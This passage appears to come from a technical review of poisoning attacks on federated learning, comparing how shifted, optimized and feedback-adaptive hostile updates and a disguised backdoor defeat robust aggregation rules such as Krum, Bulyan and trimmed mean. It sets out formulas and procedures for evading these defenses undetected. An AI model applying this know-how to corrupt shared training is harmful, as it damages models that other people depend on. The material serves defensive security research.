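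The formula gives much smaller values for most of these cases. For Bulyan, the relevant numbers are those of the second stage, when the server has already set aside many honest updates but may have kept all the hostile ones. With 12 hostile workers, the second stage has 27 updates, so the hostile share can rise from 24% to 44%.

| | Shift used | Limit for trimmed mean, first formula | Limit for Bulyan, first formula | Limit for trimmed mean, corrected | Limit for Bulyan, corrected |
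|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 12 of 51 hostile | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.36 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 of 51 hostile | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

(The Bulyan limits assume that the server sets $f$ to the true number of hostile workers.)

Baruch and colleagues said they chose 1.5 to leave a margin below 1.75. But 1.75 was the limit for 24 hostile workers out of 50, and they had only 12. With 12, the hostile value would be the median only if 14 honest workers were more extreme. On average, fewer than three of the 39 honest workers are more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on one side.

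The hostile workers therefore did not usually control the median under trimmed mean, but the attack worked anyway because it does not require that control. In the CIFAR-10 test, trimmed mean averages the 31 values nearest to the median, and a value one standard deviation from the mean will usually be among them.

This weakens the claim that the attack goes undetected. The formula was supposed to guarantee that the hostile updates look ordinary, but these tests went beyond it. They show that the rules gave hostile updates enough weight to ruin the model, but not that the updates were undetectable. All the hostile workers sent identical vectors, so a server that looked for duplicates would have found them immediately, though the attacker could respond by adding a little noise to each copy. Baruch and colleagues wrote that the attack would go unnoticed whichever defense the server chose. A referee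 objected that this holds only for the defenses they examined. Another pointed to Draco, a 2018 defense in which several workers repeat each computation, so the server doesn't have to judge whether an update looks normal.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much a shift lowers accuracy when every worker applies it and the server simply averages. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, 20.9% with 1.0 and 17.5% with 1.5. On MNIST, where honest workers agree more closely, a shift of 1.5 lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 77.8%. These are the best accuracies during training, because the server keeps the most accurate version of the model.

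They then compared the aggregation rules, with 20% of the workers hostile and a shift of 1.0. The reported drops in accuracy must be percentages of the 59.6% baseline, since a model at 59.6% accuracy can't lose 66 percentage points. The last column is a rough estimate of how far each rule's output moves, assuming that honest values are normally distributed and, for Bulyan, that every hostile update passes the first stage.

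| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Remaining accuracy | Estimated shift in the server's result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% | 1.0 |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% | 0.8–0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% | 0.5 |
| Plain averaging | 28% | about 43% | 0.2 |

Krum did worst because it uses a single update, and that update was hostile. If the squared distance between two honest updates is 2, in units of the total honest variance, then the squared distance between a hostile update and an honest one is $1+z^2$. At $z = 1$ the two distances are equal, but the hostile update has nine identical copies at distance zero, so it gets the better score. Krum's accuracy was about 20%, almost the same as when all the workers applied the shift, which suggests that it picked a hostile update nearly every time. Krum lost 33% of its accuracy even when only 5% of the workers were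 hostile.

The order was the same on MNIST, with Krum again the worst. The distance estimate does not explain that result, because it favors the honest updates at $z = 1.5$.

The comparison also lacks a control, because Baruch and colleagues don't report how Krum, Bulyan and trimmed mean performed without an attack. The 59.6% baseline is for averaging without an attack. Krum in particular learns less well than averaging even when every worker is honest, so the defenses themselves may have caused some of the losses. Trimming by rank might also have done better than the version they tested, since the same rough estimate gives it a shift of 0.3 instead of 0.5, although Baruch and colleagues say that the results are similar for all versions of trimmed mean.

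### Why the undefended server did best

Plain averaging gives each update a weight of 1/51, so ten hostile workers who shift theirs by one standard deviation move the average by $10/51$ of a standard deviation, or about 0.2. A robust rule gives more weight to updates near the center and discards the others. This helps when the hostile updates are far from the center, but here the hostile workers had placed theirs near it, and many of the discarded updates were honest.

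Averaging is still a bad choice, because an attacker who knows the server averages would return to the −59 attack. Baruch and colleagues also describe an attack for when the attacker doesn't know whether the server has a defense. One hostile worker sends an enormous vector and the others apply the small shift. The enormous vector corrupts the result if the server averages, and a robust rule that discards it is still exposed to the small shifts.

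The undefended server's good result is therefore weak evidence of how safe averaging is. It does show that a defense can make a particular attack more damaging, which a test would miss if it didn't include an undefended server for comparison.

### A backdoor in the same range

For a backdoor, the attacker doesn't push every parameter as far as possible. It looks for a combination of small changes that teaches the model the wrong answer on chosen inputs. Starting from the estimated honest average, it trains a copy of the model to minimize

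$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\text{new}_j - \text{old}_j}{z\,\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

The first term is the error on the backdoor inputs. The second penalizes changes to the parameters, more heavily where honest workers agree closely. The attacker then caps each change at $z\sigma_j$ and sends the result from all its workers.

In the experiments, 12 of 51 workers were hostile, and both $z$ and $\alpha$ were 0.2. In each round, the attacker took 1,000 random images, set a 5-by-5 square in the upper left corner of each to full brightness, and trained the model to assign them all to class 0. The table shows accuracy on normal images and, in the backdoor columns, how often the model assigned class 0 to new images with the square.

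| Rule | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, MNIST | Normal images, CIFAR-10 | Normal images, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 95.1% | 100% | 52.5% | 95.2% |
| Bulyan | 84.3% | 99.9% | 51.9% | 95.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.7% | 100% | 55.6% | 95.3% |
| Averaging | 7.3% | 36.9% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Averaging, no attack | – | – | 59.6% | 96.1% |

Averaging again diluted the attack, so much that the backdoor failed completely on CIFAR-10. But when Baruch and colleagues raised $z$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.5 on MNIST, the backdoor worked every time against averaging, and accuracy on normal images was still 95.6%.

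The claim that the attack hides in ordinary variation has much better support here than in the untargeted case. A limit of 0.2 standard deviations is below every value the formula gives for 12 hostile workers, even the corrected one for trimmed mean. About 16 of the 39 honest workers should lie farther out than this on each side, and the attacker needs only 14. Accuracy fell by less than one point on MNIST, which an operator would hardly notice, and by four to eight points on CIFAR-10, which an operator without a baseline might also miss.

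Bulyan is still vulnerable to some backdoors. In *LiBRA* (2026), a single-pixel trigger succeeded 52.79% of the time against Bulyan on CIFAR-10, and Bulyan admitted a hostile worker in 24 of 90 late training rounds. Krum, the weakest rule in the untargeted tests of 2019, admitted none. Bulyan kept the success rate below 40% in the other ten configurations.

### The proofs still hold

None of this contradicts the guarantees. For trimming by rank, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) gives the limit

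$$\|F - \bar v\|^2 \leq \frac{2f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}\,\zeta^2$$

where $\bar v$ is the honest average and $\zeta$ limits how far honest updates lie from it. With ten hostile workers out of 51, the server's result can be off by as much as $0.92\zeta$, which is more than the shifts that ruined the CIFAR-10 model.

One NeurIPS referee asked whether the paper's message, that defenses fail outside their own assumptions, was a tautology. The objection is partly right. The resilience proofs for Krum and Bulyan assume that honest updates vary little compared with the length of the gradient, and the attack exploits cases in which they vary more. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may work without it. An operator can't tell from the proof whether it will, so the experiments matter. Before 2019, published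 experiments on these rules had not included this kind of shift. In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS accepted that the attack was strong but asked for a clearer threat model, since some of the defeated methods might still be robust in the setting they were designed for.

The attack has since become a standard test. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) tests a new defense with it, finds that it hurts Krum and MultiKrum most, and makes no claim about attackers who adapt fully to the defense. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses a rule-tailored version to test a system that relies on trimmed mean. It chooses the size of shift that moves the server's result as far as possible from the honest average, instead of taking the size from a formula.

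## Attacks optimized against a known aggregation rule

The attackers described so far chose a form for the hostile update, such as a small reversal or a shift of a fixed number of standard deviations, and calculated roughly how large it could be. Fang and colleagues replaced the calculation with a search. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can run it on its own computer, try out hostile updates before sending any, and keep the one that does the most damage.

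### Pushing each parameter the wrong way

Let $w$ be the model the server would get from a round without an attack, and $w'$ the model it gets with one. For each parameter $j$, $s_j$ is 1 if the honest round would raise the parameter and −1 if it would lower it. In every round the attacker chooses the hostile updates that solve

$$\max \; s^\top (w - w')$$

If the honest round would raise a parameter by 0.1 and the attack makes it fall by 0.05 instead, that parameter adds 0.15 to the total.

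The direction of the attack matters. Fang and colleagues also tried an attack that moves the model as far as possible in any direction, testing it on logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on MNIST. With trimmed mean, this undirected attack left the test error at 10%, compared with 12% without an attack, while the directed version raised it to 52%. Krum failed under both versions.

### The largest step Krum will accept

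Searching over every possible set of hostile updates is infeasible, so Fang and colleagues simplified the attack on Krum. One hostile worker sends an update that moves every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$, opposite to the direction honest updates would move it. The other hostile workers send near copies of that update to improve its Krum score.

That leaves one unknown, $\lambda$. Fang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the $\lambda$ that Krum can accept. The attacker starts at that limit, runs Krum, and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the hostile update.

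In a nine-worker example from Xie and colleagues, six honest workers sent gradients between 0 and 0.5, and Krum selected the hostile value as long as it lay between −0.04 and −0.22. The theorem puts the limit for this case at 0.73. The attacker tries −0.73, then −0.37, then −0.18, and sends −0.18 because the search stops at the first value Krum selects. Krum would also have selected a larger negative value, up to almost −0.22.

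An attacker with partial knowledge computes the honest updates of its own workers and estimates $s$ from the direction of their average. It then looks for the largest $\lambda$ that Krum would accept if those updates were the only honest ones.

### The best attack on trimmed mean and the median

The attack on trimmed mean requires no search. If the honest round would raise a parameter, the hostile workers all send values below the smallest honest one. If it would lower the parameter, they send values above the largest. Fang and colleagues state that this is the best possible solution to their optimization problem.

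In the earlier example, two hostile workers sent −59 and the trimmed mean was 0.92 instead of 1. Any two values below 0.7, the smallest honest value, would have given the same result, and no values would have given a lower one. The shift is small, but the attacker causes it in every parameter in every round. If 20 of 100 workers are hostile and honest values follow a normal distribution, the attack moves the trimmed mean by about 0.42 standard deviations and the median by about 0.32.

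An attacker with partial knowledge doesn't know the smallest and largest honest values, so it estimates the mean and standard deviation from its own workers and sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean. With 80 honest workers, such a value has a 90% to 99.8% chance of lying beyond all of theirs, again assuming a normal distribution.

### Results on four datasets

Fang and colleagues used 100 workers, 20 of them hostile, and told the server how many were hostile. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CH-MNIST (5,000 images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients) and a breast cancer dataset of 569 patients. The workers' data had different mixes of classes. Each cell in the table gives the error rate without an attack, then with an attacker who has partial knowledge, then with one who has full knowledge.

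| Task | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.14 → 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.13 → 0.19 / 0.29 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.11 → 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.06 → 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.28 / 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.16 → 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.10 → 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.09 → 0.21 / 0.29 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.29 → 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.17 → 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.17 → 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Breast cancer | 0.03 → 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.02 → 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.17 / 0.18 |

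Under Krum, the Fashion-MNIST model did no better than guessing among ten classes. Flipping labels, the test Yin and colleagues had used, raised the MNIST neural network's error under trimmed mean only from 0.06 to 0.07.

In most cases, partial knowledge did nearly as much damage as full knowledge. The big exception is logistic regression with trimmed mean, where the error was 0.23 with partial knowledge and 0.52 with full knowledge. An attacker with partial knowledge sometimes guesses wrong about which way the honest updates move a parameter, and then pushes it the same way they do. For the MNIST neural network under trimmed mean, the attacker guessed correctly for 76% of parameters and wrongly for 24%, a net advantage of 52 percentage points. The error rose by 0.08, about half of the 0.17 increase under full knowledge.

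The training error kept falling until training converged, so a server watching for a sudden jump would not have seen one. Keeping the most accurate model from the whole run reduced Krum's error only a little, to 0.69 when the attacker had partial knowledge.

The attacks became effective only when more than roughly 10% to 15% of workers were hostile. Researchers disagree about whether such a large share is realistic. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) concluded that many of the strong attackers in this literature matter little in practice.

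### Using an attack on the wrong rule

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can guess one and attack that. Fang and colleagues tested this with partial knowledge on logistic regression.

| Attack built for | Error with Krum | Error with trimmed mean | Error with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The Krum attack raised trimmed mean's error by 3 points, while the attack built for trimmed mean raised it by 13, so their claim that the Krum attack transfers well to the other two rules is too strong. The trimmed-mean attack had no effect on Krum. Krum easily rejects a hostile update that lies 3.5 standard deviations out in every coordinate, because its squared distance from an honest update is about 13 times the total honest variance, while the squared distance between two honest updates is only 2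 times that variance.

Attacks transferred better between related rules. Bulyan uses Krum in its first stage, and the attack optimized against Krum raised Bulyan's error from 0.14 to 0.36 when the attacker had partial knowledge and to 0.38 with full knowledge.

### Why the guarantees survived

Yin and colleagues' theorems allow Byzantine workers to send anything, so attacks of this kind don't refute them. The theorems can hold even when error rates are high, because they describe how fast the error shrinks as the data grows and leave out constant factors. Fang and colleagues point out that $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $100/\sqrt{N}$ are the same in asymptotic notation.

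In their MNIST tests, each worker held about 600 images and a fifth of the workers were hostile, so the bound for trimmed mean is an unknown constant times

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{600}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{60{,}000}} \approx 0.012$$

If the constant is 1, the trained parameters are very close to the best ones. If it is 100, they can be off by 1.2. The bound covers the distance between parameters and doesn't directly limit how many digits the model gets wrong.

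Such a constant can depend on the number of parameters. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) give a worst-case error proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon d}$ for both the median and trimmed mean, where $\epsilon$ is the hostile share and $d$ the number of parameters. An error of 0.42 standard deviations may be harmless in one coordinate, but errors of that size across a million parameters combine into a vector 1,000 times as long.

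Hidden constants are only part of the explanation, because the tests also violated the theorems' assumptions. Yin and colleagues assumed that all workers draw their data from the same source, while Fang and colleagues deliberately gave them different mixes. The median's theorem also requires far more workers than the 100 used to train a logistic regression model with 7,850 parameters. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) attributes the continuing weakness of both rules to differences in the workers' data, and proposes that the server add synthetic updates before applying either rule. But these differences can't be the only cause, since the next round of attacks also succeeded when all the workers' data came from the same source.

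### One search for every rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr turned the approach into a general recipe. Every hostile worker sends the honest average plus a multiple of some fixed direction $p$:

$$V_{\text{hostile}} = \bar v + \gamma\, p$$

The attacker then looks for the $\gamma$ that moves the server's result as far as possible from $\bar v$. They tried three directions:

- the reverse of the honest average, as in Xie and colleagues' attack
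- the reversed signs of the average, as in Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum
- the negative of the honest standard deviations, as in *A Little Is Enough*

The search for $\gamma$ also continues after the first success, going back up in ever smaller steps until it reaches the largest value that works. In the nine-worker example, it would end just short of −0.22 instead of at −0.18.

The attacker tailors the recipe to each rule by changing what counts as success. Against Krum, the attack succeeds if the server selects a hostile update. Against MultiKrum and Bulyan, it succeeds if the server keeps all the hostile updates. Against trimmed mean and the median, the attacker maximizes the distance between the server's result and the honest average.

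The direction matters as much as the size. On MNIST with Krum, reversing the signs lowered the model's accuracy by 24.1 points, while reversing the average raised it by 4.7 points. On CIFAR-10 with MultiKrum, using the standard deviations did more than twice as much damage as either alternative. An attacker can find the most damaging direction in advance by simulating a small training run with its own workers' data, for example with 20 honest workers and 4 hostile ones. The direction that did best in the simulation also did best in the real run.

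### Min-Max and Min-Sum

For attackers who don't know the rule, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks that stay close to the honest updates. Min-Max uses the largest $\gamma$ for which the hostile update is no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \|V_{\text{hostile}} - V_i\| \;\leq\; \max_{i,j} \|V_i - V_j\|$$

Min-Sum instead limits the sum of squared distances:

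$$\sum_i \|V_{\text{hostile}} - V_i\|^2 \;\leq\; \max_i \sum_j \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

Min-Sum is usually the stricter condition, so its updates stay closer to the honest average. This makes it more effective against Krum and Bulyan, while Min-Max generally does more damage to rules that average many updates.

Both conditions let the attacker shift the update a long way. If honest updates differ only by random noise, Min-Sum allows a shift of about one standard deviation in every coordinate. For 10 hostile workers out of 50, the formula from *A Little Is Enough* gives only 0.25 standard deviations, or 0.47 in its first version. That attack did poorly in the new comparison partly because the comparison used the formula, whereas Baruch and colleagues had used 1.0 in their own CIFAR-10 test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who benchmarked 15 attacks and 17 defenses in *SoK*, also attribute the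 attack's weak results on CIFAR-10 to the formula's small values.

### What the attacker gained from knowledge

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested all four combinations of attacker knowledge with 20% of the workers hostile. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 with two networks, Purchase (a dataset of shopping records), and FEMNIST. FEMNIST contains characters written by 3,400 people, each of whom counts as one worker. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over these five tasks. Where the attacker doesn't know the rule, it uses the more damaging of Min-Max and Min-Sum on each task. AFA, or adaptive federated averaging, discards updates that point in an unusual direction.

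| Aggregation rule | Knows rule and honest updates | Knows honest updates only | Knows rule only | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43.6 | 31.5 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| MultiKrum | 37.6 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 35.7 |
| Bulyan | 35.2 | 33.9 | 31.1 | 31.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 28.3 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| Median | 24.2 | 23.2 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| AFA | 34.4 | 26.3 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| Average | 33.9 | 29.6 | 29.1 | 28.3 |

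An attacker who knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates did more than four fifths as much damage as one who knew both. When the attacker could see the honest updates, also knowing the rule increased the damage by 12 points against Krum and 8 against AFA, but by less than 2 against each of the other four rules.

The median's gap is so small because hostile values one standard deviation from the mean already move it as far as any attack can, which is about 0.32 standard deviations when 20 of 100 workers are hostile. The same values move the trimmed mean by about 0.31 standard deviations, out of a possible 0.42. An attacker who stays within the ordinary spread of honest updates can therefore achieve most of the possible shift without knowing which of the two rules is in use. Krum is different because it selects a single update. A hostile update slightly too far out is not selected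 and has no effect, so the attacker benefits from knowing exactly where the limit is.

The table understates the value of knowing the rule, though. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether Min-Max or Min-Sum will work better, and the wrong choice can make the attack much weaker. On MNIST with Krum, Min-Sum lowered the model's accuracy by 28.5 points and Min-Max by 0.1. An attacker who always used the same one of the two would have lowered accuracy by an average of about 25 points if they saw the honest updates and 24 to 25 if they didn't. Compared with that, knowing the rule added about 9 points in the first case and 4 to 5 in the second.

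In some rows, the attacker who knew only the rule did worse than the one who knew neither. Extra knowledge can't hurt, because an attacker who knows the rule can still use Min-Max. Some of these differences are noise from averaging only three runs. The larger ones show that the tailored attacks were not the best possible, so the table compares particular attacks and gives only a rough idea of how much the knowledge helps.

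The quality of the attack seems to have mattered more than whether the attacker knew the rule or the honest updates. In the same tests, Fang and colleagues' attacks averaged only 13 points with full knowledge of both, about half of what Min-Max achieved with neither. A designer who gave the attacker full knowledge but tested with the best published attack of 2019 would have badly underestimated the risk.

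Fang and colleagues' attack on trimmed mean already shifts each parameter as far as the rule allows in a single round, yet on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network it lowered accuracy by 15.8 points, compared with 45.8 for the new attack. This is probably because the new attack pushed every parameter the same way in every round, so the shifts added up, while the old one changed direction whenever the honest updates did. But on Purchase the new attack, like the old one, pushed against the honest average and still did 13 times as much damage, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues got the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy across the defenses they tested was 50.5% under Fang and colleagues' attack and 65.7% under both Min-Max and Min-Sum. Plain random noise lowered it to 50.3%, because some of the defenses couldn't stop even that.

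Tailoring also takes work, because someone has to devise an attack for each rule. *XFED* (2026) still uses Fang and colleagues' attack for comparison, but only against averaging, trimmed mean, the median and MultiKrum, because no version exists for the other defenses the paper covers. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) justifies publishing a new attack partly on the grounds that it demands a lot of the attacker, who must control several workers and know the server's rule.

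### The attackers' own defenses

Fang and colleagues also proposed a defense in which the server keeps a small set of test examples and computes the combined model with and without each update. It removes the updates that make the model worse and applies a robust rule to the rest. With trimmed mean, the loss-based version of the defense stopped the trimmed-mean attack completely. With Krum, the best version only reduced the error under the Krum attack from 0.72 to 0.48.

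Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reported that enormous hostile updates defeat this defense. The robust rule ignores such updates whether or not any one of them is removed, so they all look harmless in the comparison, and the server keeps some of them. In their tests, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which can only happen if the server then averages the updates it kept. But Fang and colleagues described a server that applies the robust rule again, which should discard anything enormous, so the result probably doesn't hold for their version of the defense.

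Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defense, divide-and-conquer (DnC), works as follows:

1. The server picks 10,000 parameters at random and ignores the others for the moment.
2. It subtracts the average from each update and finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
3. It measures how far each update lies along that direction and removes the most extreme ones, as many as there are hostile workers.
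4. It averages the remaining updates, using all of their parameters.

The hostile workers have to push the same way to do damage, and a strong common push creates a direction of large variation. Let $\sigma^2$ be a limit on the variance of the updates in any direction. The supporting lemma says that this method separates most hostile updates from honest ones if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\epsilon$. With a fifth of the workers hostile, that is a distance of about $5.5\sigma$. If honest noise is spread evenly over the 10,000 parameters, a shift of $z$ standard deviations in each of them has a length of $100z\sigma$, so the lemma applies once $z$ exceeds about 0.055. Baruch and colleagues had used shifts of 0.2 to 1.5. (The lemma is about whole distributions, and a server sees only a few dozen updates, so this is optimistic.)

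Unlike most earlier designers, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then built an adaptive attack against their own rule, DnC. The attacker knows everything except which parameters the server will pick, and uses the largest $\gamma$ for which DnC keeps every hostile update.

| Task | Largest loss from attacks not built for DnC | Loss from the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 4.3 | 6.1 |
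| CIFAR-10, larger network | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Without the adaptive attack, the reported loss would have been about half the true loss in two of the four cases. DnC still did far better than the older rules. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, the best older rule, MultiKrum, lost 36.8 points to the strongest attack against it.

DnC failed on FEMNIST, where people's handwriting differs and honest updates point in many directions. When the attacker could see the honest updates, Min-Sum lowered accuracy by 79.3 points, to 7.3%. When the attacker couldn't see them, the worst attack lowered accuracy by 12.7 points. This is the largest benefit from seeing the honest updates in the paper, even though Min-Sum wasn't built for DnC.

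Later results fit this pattern. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, DnC had the second-best average accuracy against attacks that manipulate updates (83.3% on MNIST and 69.8% on CIFAR-10). It did much worse when workers held different data. When workers sent a single gradient per round, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.2% with similar data to 52.3% with different data, barely above plain averaging's 51.1%. None of the benchmark's attacks was built for DnC, so these figures may overstate its robustness.

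*SpectralKrum* (2025) argues that an attacker who knows the directions in which honest updates normally vary can restrict its own updates to those directions, and it implements such an attack. The paper attributes variants to DnC that don't appear in the 2021 DnC paper, so its criticism is better evidence against this type of defense than against DnC itself.

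## Hidden rules and attackers who learn from feedback

In the adaptive attack on DnC, the attacker knew everything except which parameters the server would pick. A server could also hide the whole rule or change it from round to round. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design (Kerckhoffs's principle), but a server doesn't have to publish its rule.

### The case for secrecy

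In *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compare public aggregation rules with secret ones. They concede that hiding a single fixed rule isn't enough, because the attacker can try attacks built for different rules and keep the one that works. Their server therefore picks a rule at random from a secret list each round.

Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the damage that attack $i$ does to rule $j$. An attacker who knows the list, and how often the server uses each rule, picks the attack with the highest average damage. An attacker who knows neither has to pick blindly, and then

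$$\mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_j\,[\alpha_{ij}] \;\leq\; \max_i\,\mathbb{E}_j\,[\alpha_{ij}]$$

Suppose there are two rules and two attacks. Attack A does 10 units of damage to rule A and 2 to rule B, while attack B does 8 to rule B and 2 to rule A. If the server always uses rule B and the attacker knows it, the damage is 8. If the server picks a rule by coin toss each round, attack A averages 6 and attack B averages 5, so an informed attacker uses attack A and does 6. An attacker who also picks by coin toss averages 5.5. In this example, randomness reduces the damage by 2 and secrecy reduces it by only another 0.5. The inequality guarantees only that an average can't exceed a maximum. An attacker who tries each attack for a while and keeps the better one ends up doing 6 again.

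Because the server chooses at random, it sometimes draws a rule the attack defeats. Zhao and colleagues prove that training still reduces the loss on average if the rules that withstand the attack are drawn often enough. With four equally likely rules, one of which fails, the failing rule must raise the loss by less than three times as much as the weakest of the others lowers it.

In the experiments, 200 workers trained on FEMNIST or CIFAR-10, a fifth of them took part in each round, and 2.5% to 10% were hostile. The list contained the median, trimmed mean, Bulyan and a version of Krum that averages ten updates. Against the tailored attacks of Fang and colleagues and of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, the secret random choice lost less accuracy than any single known rule or a random choice from a known list. Zhao and colleagues plot these differences but don't report their size in numbers.

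The server does the same thing whether the list is known or secret, so the difference between the two cases comes entirely from the hostile workers' attack. None of the attacks in the study learns from earlier rounds. The rule-agnostic attacks were random noise, flipped labels and the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*. The study didn't include the stronger Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks. It therefore shows that secrecy helps against an attacker who depends on knowing the rule and doesn't try to discover it.

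### Letting the results pick the rule

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also switches rules every round, but chooses them by performance rather than at random. The server applies six defenses to the same updates, including Krum, the median, trimmed mean and DnC. It then tests each resulting model on 100 of its own examples and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

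The hybrid protects a round if at least one rule withstands the attack and the server's 100 examples are enough to identify that rule, whereas a random choice fails whenever the server draws a rule the attack can beat. The attacker may know the whole procedure, so the protection comes from the server's data rather than from secrecy.

Yue and colleagues trained with 30 workers, up to 40% of them hostile, on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of smartphone motion readings. They ran five attacks, including Min-Max and the small reversals of Xie and colleagues. No rule, including the hybrid, did best everywhere, and several of the newer ones sometimes did worse than the median or trimmed mean. The hybrid avoided collapse and had the highest average accuracy, but each aggregation took three to five times as long as with Krum, for example 1.2 seconds instead of 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

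As a baseline, they also let the server pick one of the six rules at random, which is essentially the secret server of Zhao and colleagues. The accuracy of this baseline could drop sharply on all three datasets, both under the small reversals and under another attack that pushes at an angle to the honest updates. The most likely reason this conclusion differs from that of Zhao and colleagues is that the maximum share of hostile workers was four times as high. With only ten test examples, the hybrid was occasionally worse than the random choice because it overfitted to them. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 helped little.

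Yue and colleagues then attacked their own defense. Their attack, Trapsetter, searches for a model that is close to the current one but performs badly, and steers the server toward it. It lowered accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with the other attacks, and they conclude that nobody should regard existing defenses as secure.

### What the broadcast model reveals

In ordinary federated learning, a server can hide its aggregation rule but not the rule's output. Workers need the new model to continue training, so each hostile worker sees the model before and after every round. It can subtract the old model from the new one to get the server's step, whichever rule produced it.

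How much the attacker learns from this depends on the aggregation rule. If Krum picks a hostile update, the server's step exactly matches what the attacker sent. If the server averages several updates, the attacker's contribution is mixed with the others, so the attacker needs a more indirect test.

The sequence of models also helps an attacker who never checks whether its updates got in. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, predict the next global model from the earlier ones. Let $g^t$ be the model in round $t$, and let $s_t$ and $s'_t$ be running averages that weight recent rounds more heavily:

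$$s_t = a\,g^t + (1-a)\,s_{t-1}, \qquad s'_t = a\,s_t + (1-a)\,s'_{t-1}$$

Here $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. The second average lags behind the first, and the size of the lag shows how fast the model is moving. The prediction extends that trend by one round:

$$\hat g^{\,t+1} = \frac{2-a}{1-a}\,s_t - \frac{1}{1-a}\,s'_t$$

The attacker uses the prediction as a stand-in for the honest result and retrains it to perform badly while changing it as little as possible. The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule or see any honest worker's update.

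### Chameleon Poisoning

McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, go a step further and use the broadcast model to find out whether the server accepted the last attack. Their method, Chameleon Poisoning, plants a backdoor. The hostile worker puts a white 3-by-3 square in the corner of its images of one class and labels them as another. In each round it then does the following:

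1. It trains six small models on its own data, three with the backdoor at different strengths and three without.
2. It trains a simple classifier to tell from a model's outputs on images with the square whether that model contains the backdoor.
3. It applies the classifier to the new global model. The share of images for which the answer is yes is the feedback signal $v_t$, between 0 and 1.
4. It trains its next update to minimize

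$$L_{\text{backdoor}} + \alpha_t\,L_{\text{distance}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - (\text{average of recent } v)$$

The second term measures how far the update moves the model from the last global model. If the signal is near 0, the server is probably rejecting the attack, so $\alpha_t$ is near 1 and the worker stays close to the global model. As the signal rises, $\alpha_t$ falls and the worker puts more weight on the backdoor. McGaughey and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rate reacts too slowly to serve as the signal. It stays low for some time after the server starts accepting the updates, so the worker keeps hiding longer than it needs to.

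The test used ten workers, one of them hostile, all drawing data from the same source. The table shows how often the backdoor worked at the end of training. The ordinary backdoor uses the same poisoned images but is not disguised.

| Defense | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, Chameleon | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
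| MultiKrum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| AlignIns (drops updates with unusual directions) | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| RLR (scales updates by how far workers agree) | 29.9% | 99.8% | 26.2% | 97.4% |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| RFA (a median of whole updates) | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
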